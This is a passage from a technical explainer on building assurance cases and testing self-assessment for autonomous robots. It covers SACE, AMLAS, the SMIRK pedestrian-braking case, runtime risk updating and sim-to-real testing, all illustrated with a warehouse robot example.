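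- Goal: in at least 95 percent of encounters with an overhanging load, the robot raises an alarm at least 1.5 metres before reaching it.
- Context: the stated operating conditions and a top speed of 1.5 metres per second.
- Strategy: argue separately for good light, dim light and glare.
- Solution: 59 staged encounters in each kind of light, without a miss.
- Assumption: staged loads are as hard to detect as real ones.

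The robot needs 1.35 metres to stop from full speed, so an alarm at 1.5 metres leaves a margin of 0.15 metres. Fifty-nine encounters without a miss give 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent, by the same calculation as for the alarm threshold.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with sponsorship from the British defence laboratory Dstl. The templates use a similar notation that also requires "side claims", which explain why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one. In the example, the side claim would be that good light, dim light and glare cover all the lighting conditions in the warehouse.

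They also recommend recording "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording of the robot hitting a load without an alarm. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the engineers tested the robot only with bright yellow boxes, it might still detect brown ones, but the tests would not be good evidence that it does. Recording defeaters seems worthwhile because people who have spent a year building a robot are likely to look harder for evidence that it works than for evidence that it doesn't.

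### SACE and AMLAS

The University of York publishes two methods for building an assurance case, SACE for the whole robot and AMLAS for any component that learns from data. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues split the top claim into two: that the robot is safe enough in its stated operating conditions, and that it remains safe enough if it leaves them. SACE has eight stages, each with its own argument pattern in GSN.

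| SACE stage | What it would produce for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A description of the building, the people and the robot's tasks, with typical scenarios |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | A list of situations in which a particular decision could hurt someone |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Rules for safe behaviour, such as a limit of 0.5 m/s when the camera image is poor |
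| 4. Safety requirements | A share of those rules for each subsystem, such as how early the alarm must come |
| 5. Design | A design, with reasons to expect that it can meet the requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Dangers that the design itself introduces, such as a frozen computer, and a remedy for each |
| 7. Operation outside the context | A way to recognise that the robot has left its stated conditions, and a plan for keeping the risk low there |
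| 8. Verification | A test plan, the results and reasons to trust them |

For the second stage, Hawkins and colleagues combine a scenario, the state of the surroundings and a decision. One entry might be "carrying bins down an aisle, with glare and an overhanging load, and continuing at full speed". Including the decision is useful because the same load is harmless if the robot stops.

SACE covers only a single robot, and only the work done before it enters service. It therefore doesn't address cases where 20 robots all miss the same danger under one skylight. Hodge and colleagues also point out that SACE encourages engineers to test a wide range of scenarios in simulation but gives little guidance on how.

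AMLAS takes over where a requirement falls on a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe six stages:

1. Scoping. The engineers decide which safety requirements the component has to meet. A backup elsewhere in the system can reduce what they need to show for it.
2. Requirements. They turn each one into something measurable. "Detect overhanging loads" might become "mark at least 98 percent of loads between 1.5 and 4 metres away".
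3. Data. They collect separate datasets for development, internal testing and final verification, and record how they did it.
4. Learning. They train the model, log their design choices and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verification. They test it on data that had no influence on its development.
6. Deployment. They test the model inside the whole system and record its known errors.

A robot that assesses itself needs an additional dataset to calibrate its alarm. If the engineers calibrated the alarm on the verification data, they would have no independent data left to check the miss rate.

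AMLAS also assumes that its initial requirements are correct. If the SACE analysis omitted loads in shiny shrink-wrap, the engineers could complete all six AMLAS stages correctly and still have a camera model that misses those loads.

Both methods have users outside the university. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports applications of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies*, regulators and government bodies are among those that use or recommend both methods, though this is the publisher's own account. Wide use does not show that the resulting robots have fewer accidents.

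### A case for the warehouse robot

Four claims support the top claim that the robot is acceptably safe while it carries bins between marked stations in one building, under its stated operating conditions.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| The list of unsafe conditions is adequate | HAZOP records, near-miss reports, reviews by warehouse staff | Nobody can list a danger that nobody has thought of |
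| Self-assessment detects these conditions often enough and in time | Staged encounters for each condition, with the distance at which each alarm came | Staged dangers may be easier to detect than real ones |
| Each response lowers the risk | Braking tests on dry and wet floors, a map of safe stopping places, timed calls for help | A response can cause harm itself, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath |
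| The protective layer works when self-assessment raises no alarm | The scanner's certificate, stop tests with the main computer switched off, a search for shared causes of failure | The scanner can't detect anything above its plane |

Engineers can't fully answer the objection to the first claim, but they can estimate how many unsafe conditions they have missed. Suppose two people review the warehouse separately. The first lists 20 unsafe conditions, the second lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 60 percent of the conditions on the first list. If that reviewer also found 60 percent of all the unsafe conditions, then 15 is 60 percent of the total, which is 25. The two lists contain 23 different conditions, so about two are missing. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the reviewers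 work independently and that every condition is equally easy to find. People with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number missing is probably higher.

The third claim needs a separate argument for each combination of condition and response. Slowing down is reasonable in glare, but it achieves little if the robot has lost track of its position near an unguarded loading dock, because it can still drive over the edge at 0.5 metres per second. The evidence for that condition should be a physical barrier.

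The fourth claim is false as it stands because it includes overhanging loads, which don't cross the scanner's plane. The engineers could restrict the claim to people and objects that do, and add a separate claim that overhanging loads are rare enough, or the robot slow enough, to keep the risk acceptable. Barriers on the racks and a speed limit would support the added claim. A reviewer should be suspicious of any case that relies on a scanner's certification to cover hazards outside its plane, such as loads at chest height.

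SACE also requires a claim about what happens when the robot is outside its stated operating conditions. Suppose the company holds an open day and children visit the warehouse. The operating conditions allow only adult staff, and the robot can't be relied on to recognise a child. The simplest solution is for the site manager to switch the robot off, and the case should name the person responsible for doing so.

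### The SMIRK case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, software that brakes a car to avoid hitting a pedestrian. They believe it was the first fully open case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its operating conditions are deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

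When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. An autoencoder then checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images. SMIRK brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian and the autoencoder finds nothing unusual.

The novelty detector therefore makes SMIRK less likely to brake, whereas the warehouse robot's detector would make the robot slow down. Borg and colleagues wanted to prevent needless emergency stops, which a driver can't counteract. If SMIRK wrongly rejects a pedestrian as unfamiliar, the driver can still brake. The warehouse robot has no driver, so its engineers couldn't reuse this part of the argument.

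Engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not used. The main results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
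| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The last row gives two limits because the written requirement allows 1 percent of sequences to fail, while the results table uses 3 percent. The complete system failed on 2.3 percent of sequences, so it passes only under the looser limit. An independent reviewer should catch this kind of discrepancy.

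The network alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK needed the novelty detector. But the novelty detector raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The verification images showed three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, probably because nobody in the training images wore work clothes.

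Each person appeared in about a third of the images, so SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8 percent of the images that showed him within 50 metres. That is above the 7 percent limit, although the average for all three people is well below it. Borg and colleagues checked children separately because they considered them the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of 0.81 percent. They did not report the same check for the worker. Their log of known errors includes distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not construction workers. This is a serious omission because construction workers are among the people a car is most likely to meet on the road.

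They also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios that began with the person 15 to 20 metres away. In one, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second and had barely slowed when it hit the pedestrian. The detection claim was true in that scenario, but braking did almost nothing to reduce the harm, so an assurance case needs separate claims for detection and response.

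In 13 further scenarios, the object in the road was a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid, and SMIRK never braked for any of them. This is weak evidence of how it would behave on real roads, where unfamiliar objects include animals, rubbish and fallen branches. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes contained only what they had scripted, and that almost nothing varied except the clouds.

SMIRK's developers claim it is safe only on this simulated road, and they stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. AMLAS requires evidence that the test platform represents the one on which the software will run. Because the safety claim is limited to simulation, this is very easy to show for SMIRK, as both platforms are the same simulator. For the warehouse robot, it would be one of the hardest claims to support.

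### From test cases to real dangers

SMIRK also shows how much a measured miss rate can depend on the choice of test cases. The complete system missed 0.31 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres on the internal test images and 3.2 percent on the verification images. The simulator, road and software were the same, and only the people and shapes differed. A team with only the internal test images would have claimed about a tenth of the miss rate measured on the verification images.

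For the warehouse robot, the whole second claim depends on the assumption that staged dangers resemble real ones. If a condition such as glare is more or less common in use than in the tests, engineers can correct for the difference without further tests. Suppose the robot misses 1 percent of overhanging loads in good light and 20 percent in glare. If a fifth of the staged encounters and half of the real ones take place in glare, the miss rate is 4.8 percent in the tests and 10.5 percent in use.

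For untested kinds of danger, they can work out how common these may be before the claim fails. Suppose the robot misses 5 percent of the tested kinds and all of the others, and the case allows 10 percent overall. If q is the share of real dangers that are of an untested kind, the condition is:

0.05 × (1 − q) + q ≤ 0.10

The share q must therefore be at most 5.3 percent. To support this claim, the engineers could collect reports of real dangers from the warehouse and check whether their tests included each kind. If 59 reports in a row describe only kinds that the tests included, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that q is below 5 percent. However, the reports cover only dangers that somebody noticed, and the camera model may miss the same dangers that staff overlook.

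It would be circular to use the robot's novelty detector as the only evidence that real dangers resemble the staged ones. If the detector doesn't flag shiny shrink-wrap as unfamiliar, its low scores will make the warehouse look like the tests. Photographs of real overhanging loads, each labelled with the load's height and the time of day, would be better evidence. The engineers could then stage loads to match, and ask warehouse staff to place them without telling the developers where.

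### Updating the case in use

Conditions change after a robot enters service, and parts of its case may stop being true. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, propose recalculating the risk while the robot works. They start from a bow-tie diagram, which shows how a threat can lead to a loss of control and then to an accident, with barriers along the way that may prevent it. For a threat with two barriers, the calculation is:

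accident rate = threat rate × chance that barrier 1 fails × chance that barrier 2 fails

Suppose the warehouse robot meets an overhanging load once every 10 hours. In good light, the camera model misses 2 percent of loads, and the self-assessment raises no alarm for 5 percent of those misses. The accident rate is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.0001 per hour. In glare, these rates might be 20 and 25 percent, which gives 0.005 accidents per hour, 50 times as many. If the limit in the assurance case is 0.001 per hour, the software marks the claim as invalid when it detects glare, and the robot switches to a fallback.

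Hartsell and colleagues use simulated encounters to estimate the chance that a barrier fails. If it fails in k of n encounters, they estimate the chance as (k + 1) / (n + 2), so three failures in 18 would give 20 percent. The formula never gives zero, which is sensible because a barrier that has worked in all 18 encounters may still fail in the next.

They tested the method on a simulated car in 46 scenes with different weather, some with blurred or blocked cameras. The estimated collision rate rose and fell with the number of collisions, although it was too high in the most dangerous scenes. It also fitted the results of 608 runs much better than a single fixed rate did, even though they had calculated the fixed rate from those runs. However, they seem to have used a few of the same scenes to set up the estimates, which would make the test easier. The car also averaged 0.83 collisions a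 minute, so the results are little evidence of how well the method can estimate the very low rates that a real robot needs.

Updating the risk estimate took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied the data added about 0.19 seconds to each cycle. The warehouse robot would travel 29 centimetres in that time. Its engineers could run the monitors separately from the braking software, since glare usually lasts longer than a fraction of a second.

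A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes the barriers fail independently, but the warehouse robot's camera model and self-assessment use the same image. If glare always made both fail together, the accident rate would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 per hour, four times the calculated figure. The method also fails if no monitor responds to a danger, because the estimated risk then stays low.

Safety performance indicators can reveal such errors by comparing claims with what happens in the field. They are part of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, linked to a claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the limit, something in the case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

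For the warehouse robot, one indicator could be the number of staged loads that the self-assessment misses each month. With 60 staged loads a month and a true miss rate of 5 percent, seven or more misses would occur in only about 3 percent of months, so seven would be a reasonable limit for starting an investigation. Another indicator could be the share of reported dangers that are not on the engineers' list. The number of alarms would be a poor indicator of missed dangers, because it can fall either when the aisles become safer or when a scratched lens makes the self-assessment worse.

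ReSonAte and safety performance indicators work on different timescales. The robot can use ReSonAte's live estimate to slow down within a second of the sun coming out, but only if the engineers have already modelled the effect of glare. Safety performance indicators may take a month to show a problem, but they can reveal problems that nobody has modelled. A robot that stays in service for years probably needs both.

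### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer who accepts the case will still have some doubts, and safety engineers disagree about whether to express them as numbers. One argument for numbers is that they show how small doubts add up. Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each of the warehouse robot's four claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four claims are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. A reviewer who had marked each claim "adequate" might not notice this. Numbers also help a manager decide where to spend money, since a claim with 70 percent confidence probably deserves more work than one with 95 percent.

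The main objection is that the result depends on assumptions that nobody can check. Depending on how the doubts are related, the chance that all four claims are true could be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent. The range widens as the case becomes more detailed. With 40 claims at 95 percent each, the result is 13 percent if the doubts are independent, but could be as high as 95 percent if they all have the same cause. A writer could therefore change the result by dividing the same argument into more claims, without changing the robot or the evidence. The result also leaves out any claim the writer forgot to include.

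Bloomfield and colleagues say that calculating confidence is still a research topic. In many situations, they expect reviewers to deal with each defeater until it no longer seems significant, and then to describe their confidence in words such as "adequate". SACE also relies on written arguments, and its diagrams use black squares to mark where a claim needs a separate argument for confidence.

The objections to a single total for the whole case seem stronger, but they don't apply to claims that engineers can test by counting. For example, another 59 staged encounters without a miss would lower the limit on the miss rate from 5 to about 2.5 percent. They would not reduce the doubt about whether the staged loads resemble real ones, so the engineers would probably learn more by photographing loads in the warehouse instead.

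## Testing in simulation and on the physical robot

Engineers run most robot tests in simulation because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A simulator can present the warehouse robot with thousands of overhanging loads overnight. But the results may not hold on the physical robot, and several studies have found that alarms and uncertainty estimates transfer to physical machines less well than the behaviour they are meant to monitor.

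### How many hours a safety claim needs

Suppose a robot has a dangerous failure with probability p in any hour, and the hours are independent. The chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. After n failure-free hours, engineers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05:

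upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n

To support a limit of one failure per million hours, a manufacturer needs three million failure-free hours. 100 robots running day and night would take about 3.4 years to reach that total. The warehouse fleet of 20 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 75 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Strictly, any software update that could affect safety also restarts the count, so a manufacturer that retrains its camera model twice a year would never finish. The hours also aren't fully independent, because a whole fleet can fail at once.

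A thousand simulated robots, each running at ten times real speed, would complete three million hours in 12.5 days. Simulation can also skip the uneventful hours. In the earlier calculation of contacts per hour, the warehouse robot approached a person or obstacle outside its scanner's view while its camera image was degraded once every five hours. A real robot would have to drive for about 295 hours to have 59 such encounters, whereas a simulator can run them one after another. The engineers would still need data from the real warehouse to know how often these encounters happen.

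The variety of test scenes matters more than the number of runs. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from a workshop, recommends that testers measure coverage by the objects, spatial relations, movements and conditions in the scenes.

### From recorded data to supervised use

A sensible test sequence starts where nobody can get hurt and adds real parts gradually.

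| Stage | What it can show about self-assessment | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Whether the alarm would have gone off on real images, and how early | What would have happened after the robot slowed down |
| Simulation | How the alarm, planner and fallback work together in thousands of rare dangers | The miss rate with real glare, dirt and sensor faults |
| Simulation with real hardware | Whether the alarm comes in time with the robot's own computer, motors and brakes | The effect of real images, if the images are simulated |
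| Closed site | Misses and false alarms in staged dangers, with real sensors | Dangers nobody thought to stage, and very low failure rates |
| Supervised use | False alarms per hour, and conditions missing from the engineers' list | Misses that the supervisor doesn't notice either |

Replaying recorded images takes so few resources that engineers can repeat it after every software update. However, the recording does not change in response to what the new software does. If the new version would have braked, the remaining images show the aisle from positions where the robot would not have been.

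Testing on real hardware can expose mistakes that have nothing to do with images. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025) describes a robot arm that fits a wrench onto a nut and uses a predictor to forecast when an attempt will fail. One version of the predictor, which used a moving window of recent time steps, did not transfer directly to the physical arm because the control frequency was different, so the same number of steps covered a different length of time. Engineers would probably find this problem on their first day with the real controller, but might never find it in simulation alone.

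In supervised use, a cautious supervisor may stop the robot before its alarm has been tested. If someone stops the robot two metres from an overhanging load, nobody learns whether the alarm would have gone off at 1.5 metres. The engineers can simulate what would have happened in the next few seconds, but then they are relying on the simulator again.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares four kinds of test using a small car with a camera and a depth sensor. In the first, everything was simulated. In the second, the real car drove around a room while its software received simulated sensor data. In the third, called "mixed reality", the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added. In the fourth, everything was real. The two systems tested were a neural network that steered from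 camera images and a more conventional system that located obstacles with the depth sensor. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road.

| System and course | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
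| Depth-sensor system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulator produced failures that didn't happen in reality and missed failures that did. On an easy course, neither system failed in any kind of test, so a team that had tested only on that course would have thought its simulator was accurate.

The researchers also gave the depth-sensor system the exact positions of the obstacles, so it no longer had to detect them. It then completed all eight runs on the hard course, in simulation and in reality, which means the four real-world failures came from perception. This fits the finding that using a real car helped little when its sensor data was still simulated.

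Mixed reality looks promising for the warehouse robot. Engineers could add a virtual overhanging load to the camera images from a real aisle and let the robot drive at it at full speed, with no physical load to hit. The images would include real glare and dirt on the lens, but the virtual load might not reflect the low sun as shrink-wrap does, so the engineers should still stage some encounters with physical loads. The table is also based on very few runs per cell.

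### Why an alarm may transfer worse than driving

A robot that steers slightly wrong can correct itself, because the next image shows that it is off course. There is no such feedback to correct an alarm threshold. Engineers also set the threshold at the extreme of the scores, so that ordinary images rarely exceed it. A modest shift in all the scores can therefore change the alarm rate greatly.

Suppose the warehouse robot's novelty score follows a bell curve on simulated images, with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With a threshold of 1.25, the alarm goes off on 0.6 percent of ordinary images. If noise from the real camera raises the average to 1.4, it goes off on 93 percent of them. If the real lens instead blurs fine detail and lowers the average to 0.7, an unfamiliar obstacle that adds 0.3 to the score would trigger the alarm in simulation, where the score would be 1.3,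 but not in the warehouse, where it would be 1.0.

Spacecraft researchers have measured this effect, since they have almost no labelled photographs from orbit and must train on rendered images. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained a network to estimate a satellite's orientation and used conformal prediction to put an error band around each estimate. The bands contained the true orientation in about 90 percent of new rendered images, as intended. On real photographs of a satellite mock-up, they contained it in only 21 to 38 percent under soft light and 9 to 15 percent under a harsh lamp that imitated the sun. The renderer left out the bright reflections, hard shadows and overexposed pixels seen in the photographs.

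Accuracy transferred better. When Dolgov trained more of the network's layers on rendered images, 63 to 83 percent of the resulting gain in accuracy carried over to the photographs. A team that measured only accuracy might therefore conclude that its simulation was good enough and keep error bands that were far too narrow.

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, found a partial remedy on the same images. They trained a second network to restyle rendered images to look like the photographs. Restyling changes the light and textures but is meant to leave the satellite's position alone, so the original labels still apply. Silent failures are cases where the software gives a plausible range that excludes the true position. Calibrating on the restyled images cut these from as many as 43.5 percent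 of test images to at most 3.3 percent, but it restored the promised coverage only when the target allowed a miss rate of 10 percent or more.

The restyling network needs real photographs but no labels for them, and a warehouse robot collects thousands of unlabelled images a day. This makes the method one of the easier ones to try, but it can only add conditions that appear in the photographs.

The same split appears in robots that monitor their own motion. In *FactoryNet*, Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) trained software on simulated robot arms and tested it on recordings from two real ones. The software recognised which stage of a pick-and-place job the arm was in, with 67 to 76 percent of the accuracy of software trained on real data. Fault detectors trained in the same simulator found no usable signal on either robot.

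The researchers then adjusted the simulator to reproduce the motor current for one fault, a changed payload. The detector's AUROC for that fault rose from 0.61 to between 0.91 and 0.98. However, the adjustment required real recordings of the fault, and the improvement did not carry over to the other robot. Simulation may therefore help least with faults that engineers have never recorded, which are the ones they most want an alarm for.

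### Mind the Gap

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made an early comparison of uncertainty in simulation and on a physical robot in *Mind the Gap!* They built virtual copies of an 11-metre track and a one-sixteenth-scale car. Three types of neural network learned to steer from camera images of human driving, and the researchers measured each network's uncertainty with dropout.

In ordinary driving, steering angles in simulation and on the track were statistically indistinguishable. The car's position in its lane and the networks' uncertainty both differed significantly, with higher uncertainty on the physical car. This increase was negligible for one network, small for another and large for the third. For the third network, an alarm threshold set in the simulator would probably have caused many false alarms on the track.

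Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulator and the physical car, and used 64 dropout runs per image in simulation but 16 on the track. The study therefore compares two complete test set-ups and doesn't isolate the effect of moving a trained network between them.

They then drove 642 single laps, half of them simulated, while altering the camera images. Most of the alterations were distortions such as noise, blur and fog, tested in 285 combinations of network, alteration and strength. The virtual car left the track and did not return in 152 of these combinations, and the physical car in 191. The outcome was equally severe in both settings for 58 percent of the combinations, worse on the physical car for 27 percent and worse in simulation for 15 percent. For alterations that the researchers computed specifically to mislead the networks, the pattern was reversed, and the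 outcome was never worse on the physical car. The same simulator can therefore underestimate the effects of fog and blur and overestimate those of deliberate attacks.

Uncertainty measured in simulation was still useful for choosing physical tests. The physical car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the virtual car passed. Repeating only the tests with above-median uncertainty in simulation would have skipped 44 tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. The reported figure of 5 percent missed failures is a share of all 86 tests, not of the failures. In all four missed failures the car left the track for good, and they make up 19 percent of the 21 tests that ended that way. It is therefore reasonable to use uncertainty in simulation to decide what to test first, but it is a poor reason to leave the other tests out of an assurance case.

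*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) found a similar imbalance when testing a wheeled robot. The researchers added small patches of noise to the robot's camera images as it followed a taped track. They ran each of 60 disturbances twice in simulation and once on the physical robot, which gave 120 comparisons.

| | Physical robot left the track | Physical robot stayed on |
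|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Tests that failed in simulation also failed on the physical robot 95 percent of the time, but 47 percent of those that passed in simulation failed on the robot. The physical track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may partly explain the mismatch. Even so, engineers can treat a simulated failure as a good reason to fix something, while a simulated pass should mainly be permission to try the physical test.

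### RAPT

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) used a few minutes of data from the physical robot to adapt an alarm trained only in simulation. The alarm monitors a Unitree G1 humanoid as it walks, dances or throws. A neural network learned from simulated normal motion what the joint and body sensors should measure. Fifty times a second, it scores how unexpected each measurement is, allowing for measurements that naturally vary a lot.

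For the physical tests, the researchers set the alarm thresholds from three one-minute runs in which the real robot behaved normally. With thresholds from simulated runs, the alarm could respond to every lasting difference between the real robot and the simulated one. The alarm goes off when any measurement's score exceeds its highest value in the three runs by five standard deviations. For example, if the score for a knee joint peaked at 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its threshold would be 6.5. A similar rule, with three standard deviations, applies to the average over all measurements.

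The researchers ran 78 physical trials, of which 63 included a fault such as a push, a collision, an added weight or a failed motor. With an extra check for measurements outside their normal range, the monitor detected 56 of the 63 faults and raised one false alarm in the 15 normal runs. Three other detectors, run on the same recordings, found 16 to 18 of the faults and raised two to nine false alarms.

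This is a strong result for three minutes of calibration. Half of the longer normal runs took place a day later, so the thresholds lasted at least overnight. But the samples are small, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 20 percent, and the true false alarm rate as high as 28 percent of runs. No normal run lasted more than ten minutes, so one false alarm in 15 runs is a rate of at least 0.4 an hour.

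If a motor is already worn during the three minutes of calibration on the real robot, the monitor will treat the worn motor's behaviour as normal. Like the crane monitor described earlier, it also can't warn of an obstacle in advance.

### Correcting simulated results with physical trials

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining a few physical trials with many simulated ones. The engineers run some encounters both physically and in simulation. They then use the average difference between the two to correct the result of a much larger simulation:

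corrected rate = rate in the large simulation + average of (physical result − simulated result)

Suppose the warehouse robot misses 4 percent of overhanging loads in 1,000 simulated encounters. The engineers then stage 60 encounters with the physical robot and simulate each one with the same load, light and speed. The robot misses six loads (10 percent) in the physical tests and three (5 percent) in the matching simulations. The simulated miss rate was 5 percentage points too low, so the corrected miss rate for the original 1,000 encounters is 4 + 5 = 9 percent.

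The simulations help more if the simulator correctly predicted individual encounters. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

| Evidence | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 60 physical encounters alone | 3.9 points |
| Combined, if the robot also missed the three simulated misses physically | 2.9 points |
| Combined, if the simulated and physical misses were in different encounters | 5.0 points |

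In the better case, the combined result is as precise as one from about 108 physical encounters. In the worse case, the simulations only add noise, and the result would have been better without them.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They photographed about 120 objects, turned the photographs into 3D models and repeated the physical trials in a simulator. For one controller, simulated and physical scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 physical trials, each paired with a simulated one, and 700 extra simulations, the width of the 90 percent confidence interval for the controller's average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method needed over a quarter fewer physical trials than physical testing alone would have needed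 for the same precision. For a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 percent.

Without the hardest starting position for the second controller, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped at all. The simulations separated hard positions from easy ones but could not predict the small differences among the easy ones. This matters for safety testing because a robot that is nearly ready for use succeeds almost everywhere, and its remaining failures may be the kind a simulator can't predict.

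A saving of a quarter is useful but falls far short of solving the problem of rare events. More simulations make the first part of the formula more precise, but the correction still depends on the physical pairs. Even if simulation and reality agree in all 60 pairs, the simulator could be wrong in up to 3/60, or 5 percent, of encounters. The warehouse robot's engineers would have needed a miss rate of 0.005 percent to close the gap in the earlier calculation.

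### What makes a simulator credible

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) stresses that the gap between simulation and reality consists of many smaller gaps, each from a different physical effect. A simulator can therefore model one effect accurately and another badly, so an overall claim that it is "high-fidelity" means little. *Physical AI* accordingly recommends reporting errors in sensing, robot dynamics and motors separately.

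The best evidence comes from matched runs, in which engineers perform the same manoeuvre physically and in simulation and compare the measurements. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this for their small car. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30 percent too far. Its left turns were 45 percent too tight, while its right turns were much closer to reality, perhaps because someone had tuned the simulator on right turns. Its braking distance was only about 12 percent too short, but it was travelling a third more slowly when it began to brake, so its brakes must have been much weaker than the real ones. Comparing only the final measurement can hide errors like these, which partly cancel out.

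High correlations can also mislead. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a learned simulator that generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to, and compares it with 90 real sessions for each of six robot controllers. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, which makes the simulator very useful for choosing the best controller. But a simulator that put every success rate 20 percentage points too high would have a correlation of exactly 1. The simulator also received the actions each controller had already chosen, so the comparison did not test how a controller would respond to the simulated images, which is the main thing engineers need to know for self-assessment.

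Once engineers have measured the simulator's error, they can use it as a safety margin. Suppose the alarm distance in simulation is within 0.2 metres of the physical one in nearly all matched encounters. A simulated alarm at 1.5 metres could then correspond to a physical alarm at 1.3 metres, which is too late because the warehouse robot needs 1.35 metres to stop. The engineers should therefore count a simulated alarm as early enough only if it comes at 1.55 metres or more.

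Testers also have to state the conditions under which the simulator is valid. If all the matched runs used cardboard boxes in dim and bright light, they don't show that the simulator is valid for shrink-wrap or a dirty lens, however realistic its images look. If testers tuned the simulator to fit some of the runs, they need fresh runs to check it. Running the same tests in a second simulator is a low-effort way to find weaknesses. The survey *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) cites work by Biagiola and colleagues in which different simulators gave different results for identical driving tests.

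Petersen and colleagues set a good example by publishing their simulator's known errors, such as an exaggerated difference between commanded and actual motion. They also disclose that they discarded 5,138 simulated faults because these left no measurable trace, which biases the remaining 31,428 towards faults that are easier to detect. With both counts, a reader can calculate that a detector that missed 5 percent of the remaining faults and all of the discarded ones would have an overall miss rate of 18 percent.

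### Reading a published result

Few papers discuss how well their results would transfer. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* found that 16 of 186 papers on uncertainty dealt with whether results from design or simulation remain valid in use. Readers can judge much of this themselves by checking which parts of the test were simulated, how many physical trials there were, and who chose the faults.

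*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) presents a failure predictor for driverless cars with a false alarm rate of 1 percent in normal driving. All testing used a simulated car, road and camera, and the researchers added the night, rain and snow that made the car fail. The result is good evidence that the idea can work, but it provides almost no evidence about the false alarm rate on a real road.

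| Work | Simulated parts | Physical trials | Who chose the faults or obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* | Everything | 0 | The researchers |
| SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system | Everything | 0 | The project team |
| Dixit and colleagues' robot among chairs | Calibration | 30 | The researchers |
| Munn and colleagues | Training | 78 | The researchers |
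| PROOF, the robot that walks without its camera | Training | 180 | The researchers |

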